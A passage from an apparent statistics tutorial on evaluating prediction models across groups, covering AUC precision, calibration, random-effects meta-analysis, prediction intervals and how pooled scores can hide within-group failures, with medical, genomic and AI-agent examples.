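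| MAPS | 228 | 8% | 0.81 (0.70–0.92) | −0.91 | 1.25 |
| SHOP | 1,500 | 34% | 0.84 (0.82–0.86) | 0.47 | 1.31 |

Someone who tested the model only on SHOP would have reported an AUC of 0.84, higher than the 0.77 the researchers measured on the patients used to build it, but someone who tested it only on IMASH would have concluded that it was useless.

### Reading the rows

The precision of an AUC depends mainly on how many examples there are of the rarer label. *The predictive value of machine learning for mortality risk*, a review of models for heart patients, uses this approximation for its standard error:

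SE ≈ √( A(1 − A) × [1 + h(1 − A)/(2 − A) + hA/(1 + A)] / (mn) )

Here A is the AUC, n the number of positive examples, m the number of negative ones, and h = (m + n)/2 − 1. In the Chicago registry, 29 of the 73 patients with a known outcome had a poor outcome, and the AUC was 0.73. The formula gives a standard error of 0.06. An interval of 1.96 standard errors either side of the AUC runs from 0.61 to 0.85, almost exactly the published interval.

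The formula also helps in planning a test. If the AUC is about 0.75, 200 examples split evenly between the labels give a margin of about ±0.07. A software project with 1,000 changes, 20 of them buggy, gives ±0.11. Debray and colleagues cite a recommendation of at least 100 positive and 100 negative examples for testing a prediction model, and they warn that larger samples can still give imprecise results. Seven of the 14 haemorrhage studies have fewer than 100 poor outcomes.

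The last two columns measure calibration, and both rest on log odds. If a model predicts a probability p, the log odds are ln(p/(1 − p)). Snell, Ensor and colleagues (2017), in *Meta-analysis of prediction model performance across multiple studies*, define the *calibration intercept* as the constant a that best fits the group's outcomes in

log odds of the outcome = a + predicted log odds

An intercept of 0 means that the predictions are right on average, a positive intercept that they are too low, and a negative one that they are too high. Chicago's intercept of 0.75 multiplies the predicted odds by about 2.1, so a typical patient with a predicted risk of 20% had an actual risk of about 35%. In the HHU trial, where the intercept was −1.40, the same prediction corresponded to an actual risk of about 6%. The model greatly overestimated risk in that trial because most patients (78%) arrived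 in poor condition, but only 18% had a poor outcome.

The *calibration slope* is the b in

log odds of the outcome = a + b × predicted log odds

where the fit now chooses a and b together. A slope of 1 is ideal. A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme. With b = 0.5 and a = 0, for example, a prediction of 80% corresponds to a real risk of 67%, and a prediction of 20% to a risk of 33%. A slope above 1 means that the predictions are too timid. In IMASH the slope was 0.10, so the predictions had almost no connection with what happened. (The paper gives the range of slopes as 0.53 to 1.31, which leaves this study out.)

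A model can have a good slope and still get the overall level of risk badly wrong. Van Klaveren, Steyerberg and colleagues (2019) built a model of death after head injury on European patients and applied it to 36 centres elsewhere, in *The calibrated model-based concordance improved assessment of discriminative ability in patient clusters*. The average slope was 0.90, close to the ideal of 1, but the average intercept was 1.44, which means the odds of death were about four times what the model predicted.

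### Averages and the worst group

An average over examples weights every patient equally, so it describes the model's performance for a patient picked at random from the data. Like the overall score for the 11 software projects, it barely changes when the model fails on a small group. Weighting the 14 AUCs by number of patients gives 0.75, but three studies supply 60% of the patients. If the AUC for IMASH dropped from 0.52 to 0.40, the average would fall by only 0.003.

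The average over groups, which weights every study equally, is 0.74 here. It comes closer to describing a study picked at random, which is usually what matters to a hospital thinking of adopting the model. But it treats the AUCs from HHU's 60 patients and Tirilazad's 3,552 as equally reliable. Neither average shows that one study in the table has an AUC close to guessing.

The two averages nearly agree here, but the choice of weights can matter a lot. In *Assessing discriminative ability of risk models in clustered data*, van Klaveren, Steyerberg and colleagues (2014) averaged the AUCs of a head-injury model over 35 European centres. The average was 0.75 with equal weights and 0.84 with a standard method that weights each centre by the precision of its estimate. The two differed partly because one small centre had a very small standard error. The estimated standard error of an AUC shrinks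 as the AUC approaches 1, so a small centre that scores very high by luck can receive a large weight.

They also distinguish these averages from a single AUC calculated over all patients, which was 0.80 and includes comparisons between patients in different centres. The researchers argue for comparing patients only within a centre, because doctors choose among the patients in their own hospital. The same reasoning applies to a team deciding which of its own code changes to review.

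*Worst-group accuracy*, or the worst group's AUC, can show that something is wrong, but the lowest of many noisy measurements is usually low partly by chance. In 2019 van Klaveren and colleagues simulated 40 centres of 200 patients, where the measured AUC of a centre typically missed its true value by 0.048. If all 40 centres had the same true AUC of 0.745, the lowest measured value would still be about 0.64, because the minimum of 40 random draws lies on average 2.2 standard deviations below the mean. A company with 40 small projects should expect an alarming worst score even if the model works equally well in all of them. Adding groups tends to lower the minimum, so the worst of 40 is not comparable with the worst of 10.

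IMASH's AUC, however, is six standard errors below the average (its standard error is 0.036), so luck is not a plausible explanation for the difference.

The same paper tests a way to make estimates for small groups less erratic. It pulls each centre's calibration toward the average of all centres and calculates the AUC that would result. In the simulation, this reduced the overall typical error from 0.047 to 0.028. However, the estimate for the centre with the lowest true AUC (0.664) was on average 0.051 too high, and its typical error was no smaller than that of the ordinary AUC. The method is therefore a poor choice for anyone whose main concern is the worst group.

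### Separating chance from real differences

Even if the model worked equally well in all 14 studies, the measured AUCs would differ, because each study has a limited number of patients. This is sampling error, and each study's standard error measures it. There may also be real differences between the studies. Random-effects meta-analysis, a method that medical statisticians use to combine studies, estimates how large these are. It assumes that

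measured AUC in group i = true AUC in group i + sampling error

and that the true AUCs follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation τ (tau). Tau is the *between-group variation*: how much true performance differs from group to group, beyond chance differences due to sample size.

De Winkel and colleagues report the mean but neither tau nor a range for a new study. The rounded figures in the table above are enough to calculate both. The calculation starts with each study's standard error, s, which is the width of its 95% interval divided by 3.92 (twice 1.96). IMASH's interval is 0.14 wide, so its standard error is 0.036. Tirilazad's standard error is 0.010.

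Next, give each study the weight w = 1/s², and calculate the weighted average ȳ of the AUCs y. Here it is 0.77. Then calculate

Q = Σ w(y − ȳ)²

which adds up the squared distances from the average, each measured in standard errors. If sampling error were the only source of differences, Q would be about k − 1, where k is the number of groups. With 14 studies that would be 13, and the actual value is 142.

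The *I-squared statistic* turns this excess into a share:

I² = (Q − (k − 1)) / Q = 129/142 = 91%

About 91% of the variation in the measured AUCs reflects real differences between the studies (the paper gives 92%). This percentage, I², depends heavily on the size of the groups, so a high value is not by itself a sign that performance varies widely, though people often read it that way. If tau is 0.03 and every hospital's standard error is also 0.03, I² is about 50%. With nine times as many patients at each hospital, the standard errors fall to 0.01 and I² rises to 90%, although the model's performance varies no more than before.

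Tau itself is in the same units as the AUC. One common estimate, due to the statisticians DerSimonian and Laird, is

τ² = (Q − (k − 1)) / (Σw − Σw²/Σw)

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. For the haemorrhage model, τ² is 0.0045 and tau is 0.067. If the true AUCs follow a normal distribution, about a third of studies have a true AUC more than 0.067 above or below the mean.

To estimate the mean, each study now gets the weight w* = 1/(s² + τ²):

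μ̂ = Σw*y / Σw*  and  SE(μ̂) = 1/√Σw*

The new weights are much more even, because a large sample reduces a study's sampling error but not how much the study truly differs from the others. Tirilazad and SHOP each fall from 27% of the total weight in the first average to 9%, and IMASH rises from 2% to 7%. The mean is 0.74 and its standard error is 0.020, so the 95% confidence interval is 0.74 ± 1.96 × 0.020, or 0.70 to 0.78. This agrees with the published result.

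### From the average to the next group

A confidence interval for the average AUC describes uncertainty about the mean of all studies like these, not the AUC a new hospital will get. With thousands of studies, the interval would shrink almost to a point, but hospitals would still differ from one another. An average AUC of 0.74 with a confidence interval of 0.70 to 0.78 therefore doesn't imply that a new hospital's AUC will be at least 0.70.

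What the hospital needs is a *prediction interval for a new group*. Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter (2009), in *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis*, proposed the simple version that most people use:

μ̂ ± t × √(τ² + SE(μ̂)²)

A new hospital's true AUC may differ from μ̂ because hospitals vary around the mean and because the estimated mean is itself uncertain. The two terms under the root are the variances of these errors, which add because the errors are independent. The multiplier t comes from the t-distribution with k − 2 degrees of freedom and is larger than 1.96 to allow for the uncertainty in tau. *When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* describes this use of the t-distribution as an ad hoc modification, and it has no exact justification.

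With 14 studies t is 2.18, so the interval for the haemorrhage model is

0.74 ± 2.18 × √(0.0045 + 0.0004) = 0.74 ± 0.15

or about 0.59 to 0.89. A new hospital might find the model excellent or close to worthless. By the same formula, the chance that its true AUC falls below 0.70 is about three in ten, although 0.70 is the bottom of the confidence interval. More studies of the same kind would hardly help. Even with tau and the mean known exactly, the range would be 0.61 to 0.87. The AUC that the hospital then measures on its own patients would vary more again, because the interval covers only true performance.

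Calibration is even less predictable. The average intercept is −0.06, but it is close to the ideal value of zero only because errors in opposite directions cancel. Its confidence interval is −0.37 to 0.24. A tau of about 0.56 reproduces that interval and implies a prediction interval of about −1.3 to 1.2. In a new hospital, a predicted risk of 20% could therefore correspond to a real risk from 6% to 45%.

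A model can have similar average performance in two sets of groups, yet its performance in a new group may be much harder to predict for one set than for the other. In the 2014 paper by van Klaveren and colleagues, the head-injury model had a mean AUC of 0.77 in the European centres and 0.75 in 21 Asian centres. The prediction interval for a new centre was 0.60 to 0.95 in Europe and 0.67 to 0.83 in Asia. A hospital that needs an AUC of at least 0.65 can therefore be more confident in the model if it is in Asia, even though the average is slightly higher in Europe.

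The formula assumes that true AUCs are normally distributed, which can't be quite right because an AUC can't exceed 1. Snell and colleagues simulated many sets of 1,000 very large studies and found that the true AUCs were often skewed, especially if the effects of the inputs varied between studies. They recommend converting each AUC to ln(AUC/(1 − AUC)), doing the calculation on that scale, and converting the results back. For a heart-disease model tested in 25 medical practices, this moved the prediction interval from 0.69–0.97 to 0.67–0.92. For the haemorrhage model it gives about 0.55 to 0.87. Van Klaveren and colleagues found in 2014 that the plain scale fitted their European centres better, but a few dozen noisy AUCs are weak evidence about the shape of a distribution. The converted scale seems the safer default, and *Clinical prediction models for mortality in patients with covid-19*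 used it. The choice of scale has little effect on the mean and more on the ends of the interval, which matter most to a new hospital.

### Why a correct model can have a low AUC

Even a correct model has a lower AUC in a group whose cases have similar risks. Suppose half the patients in one hospital have a 10% risk and the other half a 90% risk. A model that predicts these risks exactly has an AUC of 0.90. In a second hospital, where the risks are 40% and 60%, a model that is again exactly right has an AUC of only 0.60. No model based on the same information could do better. So a low AUC for one group may mean that the model is wrong for that group, or only that the group's cases have similar risks.

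The *model-based AUC* helps to distinguish these. It is the AUC the model would have in a group if all its predicted probabilities there were correct. Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg (2016), in *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models*, estimate it by simulation. For each case in the new group, they draw a made-up outcome using the model's predicted probability, so that a case with a prediction of 0.3 becomes positive 30% of the time. They calculate the AUC on these outcomes, without using the real ones, and average it over at least 100 repetitions.

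If the model-based AUC is well below the AUC in the original data, the new group has a narrower mix of cases. If the AUC on real outcomes is well below the model-based AUC, the model's predictions are wrong for the group. An AUC on real outcomes far above the model-based AUC is also a sign of a mismatch, because the inputs predict more strongly in that group than the model assumes.

Nieboer and colleagues checked this in simulations in which a single input predicted the outcome and the original AUC was 0.92. When they made the new patients more alike and left the relationship unchanged, both the AUC and the model-based AUC fell to 0.88. When they made the new patients more varied and weakened the relationship, the AUC stayed at 0.92, but the model-based AUC was 0.96. The greater variety among patients had masked the model's error, so an unchanged AUC does not prove that the relationship a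 model learned still holds in new patients.

An alternative test, which shuffles patients between the old and new data to see whether the AUC has changed more than chance would explain, did badly in the same simulations. It flagged the model in up to 39% of runs where the model was correct and in at most 3% of runs where it was wrong.

For the haemorrhage model, the AUC in the original data was 0.77. Six of the held-out studies show how the comparison works:

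| Held-out study | AUC on real outcomes | Model-based AUC | Membership AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISAT | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| IHAST | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| IMASH | 0.52 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Leeds | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| HHU | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| SHOP | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.78 |

ISAT excluded 90% of the patients it screened, and 96% of those it enrolled arrived in good condition. A correct model would have reached an AUC of only 0.70 on these patients, so the observed 0.68 was only slightly low. The same explanation applies to IHAST, which enrolled nobody in poor condition. IMASH had as varied a mix of patients as the original data, and a correct model would have reached 0.78. The model's AUC there was 0.52, so its predictions were wrong for these patients, as the slope of 0.10 also suggests.

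De Winkel and colleagues interpret the comparison the other way round, attributing the gap between the real and model-based AUC, and so the poor results in IMASH and Leeds, to the mix of cases. This contradicts both the definition that Nieboer and colleagues use and the arithmetic, since the model-based AUC already accounts for the mix of cases. De Winkel and colleagues don't identify what went wrong in IMASH. The trial lacked data on the size and location of the aneurysm, but so did others where the model did better. It did record age and clinical condition, so an AUC this close to 0.5 is strange enough that the first thing to check is how the trial coded its data.

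The researchers filled in missing values using data from all the studies, including the one held out. They note that this may make the studies look more alike than they are and the model look better than it is. The true variation may therefore be larger than the figures above.

The last column comes from a *membership model*, a second classifier trained to distinguish patients in the held-out study from those in the other studies. It uses the same inputs as the prediction model, plus the outcome. An AUC near 0.5 means that the held-out patients closely resemble the rest, so testing on them shows little beyond reproducibility. A high AUC means that the groups are very different, which makes the test harder and a success more informative. HHU's patients are easy to distinguish (AUC 0.93), yet the prediction model ranked them about as well as the patients it was built on. However, HHU had only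 11 poor outcomes, too few for this result to be strong evidence. MASH has the lowest membership AUC in the collection, 0.62, so its good result is weaker evidence that the prediction model would work on an unusual group of patients.

A membership model measures how much the groups differ, but not whether the difference matters for prediction. IMASH has the worst result in the data and SHOP the best, though their membership AUCs are nearly the same.

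### Too few cases and too few groups

In a small group, the interval may be too wide to support any conclusion. The interval for Leeds runs from 0.52 to 0.79, a range that includes both nearly useless and good performance. The model-based AUC of 0.76 lies inside it, so we can't tell whether the model fails in Leeds or its measured AUC was low by chance, given only 22 poor outcomes. Deleting such rows would bias the breakdown toward large hospitals. It is better to print them with their intervals, avoid ranking them, and let the random-effects weights reduce their influence. When Snell and colleagues repeated their analysis of the 25 practices without the four that had 20 or fewer positive cases, the prediction interval hardly changed.

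A shortage of groups is harder to fix, because tau is a standard deviation, which is hard to estimate from a few values. Even if the true AUCs of 14 groups were known exactly and had a standard deviation of 0.067, tau could plausibly be anywhere between about 0.05 and 0.11. With five groups, the range would be 0.04 to 0.19. Sampling error widens both ranges. A single study can also have a large effect on the estimate. Without IMASH, tau for the haemorrhage model falls from 0.067 to 0.054, and the prediction interval narrows from 0.59–0.89 to 0.63–0.88.

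The confidence interval has a good remedy for this problem. Partlett and Riley (2016), in *Random effects meta‐analysis*, simulated thousands of meta-analyses with known answers. With five studies of equal size and large real differences, the ordinary 95% interval contained the true mean only 88% of the time. The Hartung–Knapp correction raised this to 95%. It multiplies the standard error by √q, where

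q = Σw*(y − μ̂)² / (k − 1)

and replaces 1.96 with a value from the t-distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. For the haemorrhage model it widens the interval slightly, to 0.69–0.79.

No correction works as well for prediction intervals. Partlett and Riley conclude that the standard formula is sound only when I² is above 30% and the studies are of similar size. Even these conditions seem too lenient, because in their simulations with ten studies of equal size and an average I² of 43%, a 95% prediction interval contained the new study's true value 88% of the time.

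A 95% prediction interval is supposed to cover 95% of the possible true values on average over many meta-analyses, but Mátrai, Kói and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis*, found that a single interval's coverage can be far from 95%. They tested the parametric bootstrap, a more elaborate method that keeps the average near 95% with as few as three studies. With five studies and an I² of 71%, 60% of its intervals were too wide, covering more than 99% of the true values. A minority that covered only 20% to 60% brought the average back down. In some simulations with little real variation, the standard method often estimated tau as zero. Its intervals were then much too narrow, and with 30 studies many covered only about 40% of the true values.

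Advice on the minimum number of groups varies. The Cochrane Handbook, a standard guide to medical reviews, encourages prediction intervals from five studies. Mátrai and colleagues advise against them with fewer than 15 studies, or fewer than 30 if I² is under 50%, so their rule excludes the 14 haemorrhage studies. The prediction interval of 0.59 to 0.89 is still a better guide for a new hospital than the confidence interval, but its ends are uncertain by several hundredths, and it may not contain exactly 95% of new hospitals.

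Most tests of pooled models have fewer than 15 groups. The ECG study in the previous section had five sources. With so few, it is better to report every group's result and omit the prediction interval, as some statisticians recommend for small meta-analyses. Splitting five hospitals into fifteen wards would meet the 15-group minimum, but the interval would then apply to a new ward in one of those five hospitals, not to a new hospital.

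### What to report

TRIPOD-Cluster is a checklist of 19 items for papers that build or test a prediction model on data from several groups. The original TRIPOD checklist of 2015 has 22 items and doesn't address the issues that such data raise. TRIPOD-Cluster covers pooled data from existing studies, single studies run at many centres, and health records from many practices or hospitals, but not repeated measurements of the same person.

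According to Debray and colleagues, who explain the checklist, authors with grouped data need to report several things beyond the usual ones:

- how they found the data sources and decided which were eligible
- how they prepared the data
- how they assessed each source's risk of bias
- how much the model's parameters vary between groups
- how much its performance varies between groups

The item on parameters is easy to overlook, but it bears on the same-relationship claim, which a table of performance cannot support.

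De Winkel and colleagues followed the 2015 checklist. They report I² for the AUC, intercept and slope, but no tau or prediction interval, so a hospital that reads only their summary cannot tell what range to expect. But they also give an estimate and an interval for every study, so anyone can calculate that range in a spreadsheet.

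## How a good overall score can hide opposite behaviour in the groups

The results in every group can contradict the overall score. Statisticians call this *Simpson's paradox*, in which a relationship in the combined data reverses or disappears within the groups. *When Numbers Mislead Us* (Charpentier, 2025) gives an invented example with two hospitals of 80 patients each.

| Patients | Deaths in hospital A | Deaths in hospital B |
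|---|---|---|
| In poor health | 36 of 60 (60%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |
| In good health | 4 of 20 (20%) | 18 of 60 (30%) |
| All | 40 of 80 (50%) | 32 of 80 (40%) |

Hospital A has the lower death rate for both kinds of patient but the higher rate overall, because most of its patients arrive in poor health. An overall rate is an average weighted by the size of each subgroup, and those weights differ between the two hospitals. Edward Simpson described this effect in 1951. In 1973, six departments at Berkeley together admitted 44.5% of the men who applied and 30.4% of the women, yet four of the six admitted women at a higher rate than men. More women than men had applied to the departments that rejected most applicants.

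Learned models have the same problem because training rewards any pattern that reduces error in the combined data, including patterns that exist only between groups. *Finding Non-Redundant Simpson's Paradox from Multidimensional Data* (Yang, Pei and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes several variants of the paradox. In an association reversal, the relationship has one direction in the combined data and the opposite direction inside the groups. In Yule's association paradox, a relationship appears in the combined data but not inside the groups. The regression below is an association reversal, and the classifier after it is an example of Yule's paradox.

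### A regression line with the wrong slope

Suppose a company records the hours of review each software release gets (x) and the bugs per thousand lines that users later report (y). It has three projects with two releases each and fits one straight line to all six releases.

| Project | Releases (x, y) | Mean of x and of y | Slope inside the project | R² of the pooled line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
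| Simple | (0.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 0.5) | 1 | −1 | −2.8 |
| Moderate | (2.5, 3.5) and (3.5, 2.5) | 3 | −1 | −2.3 |
| Complex | (4.5, 5.5) and (5.5, 4.5) | 5 | −1 | −2.8 |

Inside every project, x has a variance of 0.25, and an extra hour of review goes with one bug fewer. But complex projects get more review and have more bugs anyway, so the line that best fits all six releases slopes upward:

predicted y = 0.51 + 0.83x

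The usual score for a regression is

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared distances of y from its mean)

R² is 1 for a perfect model and 0 for a model that always predicts the mean. For all six releases, the squared errors add up to 5.5 and the squared distances from the mean to 17.5, so R² is 0.69, which many people would call good. For the simple project, the line predicts 0.93 and 1.76 bugs, but the real figures are 1.5 and 0.5. The squared errors add up to 1.91 and the squared distances from the project's own mean to 0.5, so R² is 1 − 1.91/0.5 = −2.8, much worse than predicting the project's mean every time.

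The formula for the slope of a least-squares line shows where the wrong sign comes from:

b = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ(x − x̄)²

A release's distance from the overall mean is its distance from its own project's mean, x̄g, plus that project's distance from the overall mean:

x − x̄ = (x − x̄g) + (x̄g − x̄)

The same holds for y. When these are put into the formula and multiplied out, the terms that mix the two kinds of distance cancel, because distances from a project's own mean add up to zero. If W is the sum of (x − x̄g)² and B is the sum of (x̄g − x̄)², both over all releases, what remains is

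b = [W / (W + B)] × b_within + [B / (W + B)] × b_between

Here b_within is the slope after measuring each release relative to its own project's averages, and b_between is the slope of the line through the project averages. In the example W = 6 × 0.25 = 1.5 and B = 2 × (4 + 0 + 4) = 16, so

b = 0.086 × (−1) + 0.914 × (+1) = 0.83

The pooled slope is thus an average of the within-project and between-project slopes, weighted only by how widely x varies within and between projects. Review time varies far more between projects than within them, so the pooled slope is close to the between-project slope. It would turn negative only if the variance of x within projects exceeded 2.67, which is more than ten times its actual value.

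Holding out whole groups may not expose the problem. If the company trains on two of the projects, tests on the third, repeats this for each project and scores all six predictions together, R² is still 0.42. Scoring each held-out project separately gives R² values of −7.3, −2.5 and −7.3.

The pooled line is useful only for guessing which project will have more bugs. A manager who mistook it for the effect of review would cut review time and could then expect more bugs. The sociologist William Robinson warned about this kind of inference in 1950. As Charpentier recounts, US states with more immigrants had higher literacy, although immigrants were on average less literate than other residents.

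### A classifier that outputs only the dataset

Dataset A has 90 positive examples and 10 negative ones, and dataset B has 10 positive and 90 negative. A model gives every example from A a score of 0.9 and every example from B a score of 0.1, so its scores depend only on which dataset an example came from.

The positive and negative examples form 100 × 100 = 10,000 pairs. In the AUC, a pair counts 1 if the positive example has the higher score, 0 if it has the lower one, and 0.5 if the scores are equal.

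| Positive example from | Negative example from | Number of pairs | AUC for these pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 90 × 10 = 900 | 0.5 (all ties) |
| B | B | 10 × 90 = 900 | 0.5 (all ties) |
| A | B | 90 × 90 = 8,100 | 1 |
| B | A | 10 × 10 = 100 | 0 |

The pooled AUC is (450 + 450 + 8,100 + 0) / 10,000 = 0.90. Accuracy is also 0.90, because calling everything in A positive and everything in B negative gets 180 of 200 examples right. Inside each dataset the AUC is 0.50, the same as guessing.

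Most per-group measures would not reveal that the model cannot distinguish between examples within a dataset. Its accuracy is 90% in both A and B because it always predicts the more common label. It is also perfectly calibrated in both, because 90% of the examples with a score of 0.9 are positive and 10% of those with a score of 0.1 are. Of the measures covered so far, only the AUC inside each dataset reveals the problem.

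The same sorting of pairs works for any number of groups. If group i has Pᵢ positive examples and group j has Nⱼ negative ones, out of P and N in total, then

pooled AUC = Σᵢ Σⱼ (PᵢNⱼ / PN) × AUCᵢⱼ

where AUCᵢⱼ compares positives from group i with negatives from group j. The proof is only that every pair belongs to exactly one combination of i and j. Sudjianto and Liu (2025), in *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics*, present this as the first formal decomposition of its kind, but *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022) already has the version for two groups and refers readers to work from 2019.

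It is often enough to separate the pairs within groups from the pairs across groups, as Bulut (2026) does in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*:

pooled AUC = λ × (AUC within groups) + (1 − λ) × (AUC across groups)

λ is the share of pairs in which both examples come from the same group. In the example, λ is 0.18 and the AUC across groups is 8,100/8,200 = 0.988, so the pooled AUC is 0.18 × 0.5 + 0.82 × 0.988 = 0.90.

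λ shrinks quickly as groups are added. With k groups of equal size and equal label rates it is 1/k, so for a company with forty similar projects 2.5% of the pairs fall within a project. The other 97.5% measure how well the model ranks a change in one project against a change in another. And a group with only one label contributes no within-group pairs at all. In Fomin's benchmark of malicious and harmless prompts, that applies to eleven of the 17 datasets.

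Pooling can also make a good model look bad. A model can rank examples perfectly inside each group but score every example in one group above every example in the next, regardless of the label. With k groups of equal size and half the examples in each group positive, its pooled AUC is 1/2 + 1/(2k). For forty groups that is 0.51, although the AUC inside every group is 1.

When researchers compare two models, one can score higher in every group and lower overall. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi, 2026) compares every pair of 35 methods for estimating how uncertain a language model is about its answers, using 11,019 answers from one model on four question-answering tasks. In the half of the data kept for confirmation, one method had the higher AUC on all four tasks in 239 of the 595 pairs. For 66 of those, the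 other method had the higher pooled AUC under some mixture of the four tasks. All 66 reversals disappeared when the researchers put each method's scores on a common scale across tasks, so they came from differences in scale and not from how well the methods ranked answers within a task.

### Pooled scores in genomics and AI agents

Neural networks such as Enformer predict how active a gene is from its DNA sequence. *Personal transcriptome variation is poorly explained by current genomic deep learning models* scores them in two ways, using data from 421 people. Across 3,259 genes within one person, the correlation between Enformer's predictions and the measured activity averaged 0.55. Across the 421 people for one gene, the correlations centred close to zero. The network could predict which genes were more active, but not which people had a more active copy of a given gene. A doctor interested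 in one patient's variants would need the second kind of prediction.

*Benchmarking of deep neural networks for predicting personal gene expression* compares predicted and measured activity across people for each of 6,825 genes. The average correlation was 0.01. The correlation differed significantly from zero for 598 genes, and for 195 of those it was negative, meaning that the network tended to predict higher activity for people whose gene was less active. Newer models still have this problem. *Disease relevance and replicability of deep learning gene expression prediction* (Zhang, Tasaki and colleagues, 2026) attributes most of the high overall scores to the difference between genes that are switched on and genes that are switched off.

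Predicting when software agents will fail closely resembles the classifier example. An agent here is a language model that works through a task in many steps. Developers want to predict early in a run whether it will fail, so that they can stop it and save money. Published predictors often have reported AUCs between 0.85 and 0.94. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) describes two programming tasks that the same agent attempted ten times each. The agent solved one task nine times and the other once. A predictor that gives every run its task's failure rate has a pooled AUC of 0.90 but an AUC of 0.50 within each task.

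In the larger collections of repeated runs, more than 99.93% of the pairs compared runs from different combinations of task and model. A predictor that knew only how often each combination failed, and nothing about the individual run, reached a pooled AUC of up to 0.945, above the range of the published predictors. Within a task, real monitors that observed the early part of a run had AUCs of 0.50 to 0.55. Stopping runs early began to help only at AUCs of about 0.84 to 0.93.

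Bulut found the same pattern when predicting, from a language model's internal activations, whether it will answer a mathematics problem correctly. He rebuilt a published probe as closely as he could. Given the first four tokens (word fragments) of the answer, the probe had a pooled AUC of 0.849, but its AUC among attempts at the same problem was 0.496. If a dataset has only one attempt per problem, λ is zero, so a high pooled AUC cannot by itself show that a probe detects anything about the attempt. Researchers then need to compare the probe with a baseline that uses only what is known before the attempt starts. In Bulut's comparison, such a baseline had an AUC of 0.83 on held-out problems. Adding signals from the start of the run raised it to 0.85, a difference that chance could explain.

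The pooled figure is still valid. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that, under a fixed budget, allocating computing time by task difficulty worked better than stopping runs early. A pooled AUC suits decisions that rank examples from different groups against each other, such as a single review queue for the whole company, though it describes only groups whose typical risk the model already knows or can infer. For decisions within one group, the within-group AUC is the relevant one, as van Klaveren and colleagues argued for hospitals.

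### Reversals inside a single new dataset

The groups so far have been identified ones, such as a project or a task. A model can also behave differently for some kinds of patient within a single hospital, and nobody may have recorded which patients those are. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues looked for such hidden groups in benchmarks that test models on new sources of data (*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, 2025).

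When researchers train many models on the same data and plot each one's accuracy on familiar data against its accuracy on new data, the points usually lie close to a rising line. This well-known pattern suggests that a team can choose the model with the best accuracy on familiar data and expect it to do best on new data too. Many researchers also take it as a sign that shortcuts, which help on familiar data and hurt on new data, are uncommon.

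Salaudeen and colleagues trained 1,800 models on chest X-rays from four public datasets to tell whether an X-ray showed any abnormality, then tested them on 71,433 images from another hospital system. Across all the new images, the correlation between the models' accuracy on familiar data and their accuracy on the new data was 0.86. The researchers then looked for a subset of the new images with the most negative correlation possible. They gave each image a weight between 0 (leave out) and 1 (keep) and adjusted the weights step by step, holding the subset near a target size. On a subset of 55,000 images, 77% of the total, the correlation was −0.60, so models that were more accurate on familiar data tended to be less accurate on these images.

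Salaudeen and colleagues searched for the largest subset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower, and its size varied greatly between datasets. It contained about half of a dataset of online comments, a quarter of the pictures from a wildlife camera, and 250 of 3,929 images (6%) in PACS, where the models learned from photographs, paintings and cartoons and were tested on sketches.

A serious objection is that a search through thousands of images will always find some subset that reverses the order of two models. Suppose two models classify 100 images. Both are right on 60, only the better model is right on another 20, only the worse model is right on 10, and both are wrong on the last 10, so they score 80 and 70. If we remove 11 of the 20 images that only the better model got right, the worse model wins by 70 to 69 on the remaining 89. A search can therefore reverse the order while keeping most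 of the data, even if there is nothing special about the images it keeps.

Salaudeen and colleagues made three checks that bear on this.

- They chose each subset using 60% of the models, tuned the search on another 20%, and measured the final correlation on the remaining 20%. The trick with two models works by exploiting the particular mistakes of those models, and it would not carry over to others. The negative correlation did carry over. It became weaker, but the conclusion held, when the models used for the search and those used for the test came from different families of neural network.
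- They drew random subsets of the same sizes. At 55,000 X-rays the correlation was 0.84, so taking a smaller sample does not produce a reversal by itself.
- They selected the images that the models most often got wrong. For the X-rays the correlation on these was near zero in small subsets, as low as −0.44 at 7,500 images, and 0.84 at 55,000. Difficult images may therefore account for part of the reversal in small subsets but not for the reversal in large ones.

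There is good evidence that many models share a pattern of errors on the X-rays that gets worse as accuracy on familiar data improves, but the exact size of the affected group is less certain. A table of repeated resampling in the same paper gives −0.97 at 40,000 images (more than half of the total), −0.46 at 55,000, with a standard error of 0.14, and −0.02 at 60,000.

The other datasets are more doubtful. A few unusual models can dominate an ordinary correlation, so the researchers also calculated a correlation based on the models' ranks. For the X-rays, the rank correlation was still negative, at −0.32 for 55,000 images and −0.98 for 40,000. But switching to ranks changed the correlation from −0.30 to +0.35 for the 250 sketches in PACS, and from −0.62 to +0.28 for 60,000 tissue images from one hospital. Neither of these two subsets is solid evidence that better models tend to do worse,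 although the researchers report that using ranks did not change their conclusions.

The checks also leave a larger gap, because the researchers held out models but not images, and every X-ray took part in the search. The results therefore show that further models of this kind would make similar errors on the same 55,000 images. They do not show that three quarters of the hospital's next patients would be affected, and they provide no rule for recognising an affected patient. The subset did differ somewhat from the whole. For instance, 68% of its patients had a less common abnormality of the lining of the lungs, against 61% overall, but that difference is too small to be much help in identifying affected patients. A stronger test would choose the subset from half of the images, find a rule based on recorded characteristics that picks out similar images, and apply the rule to the other half.

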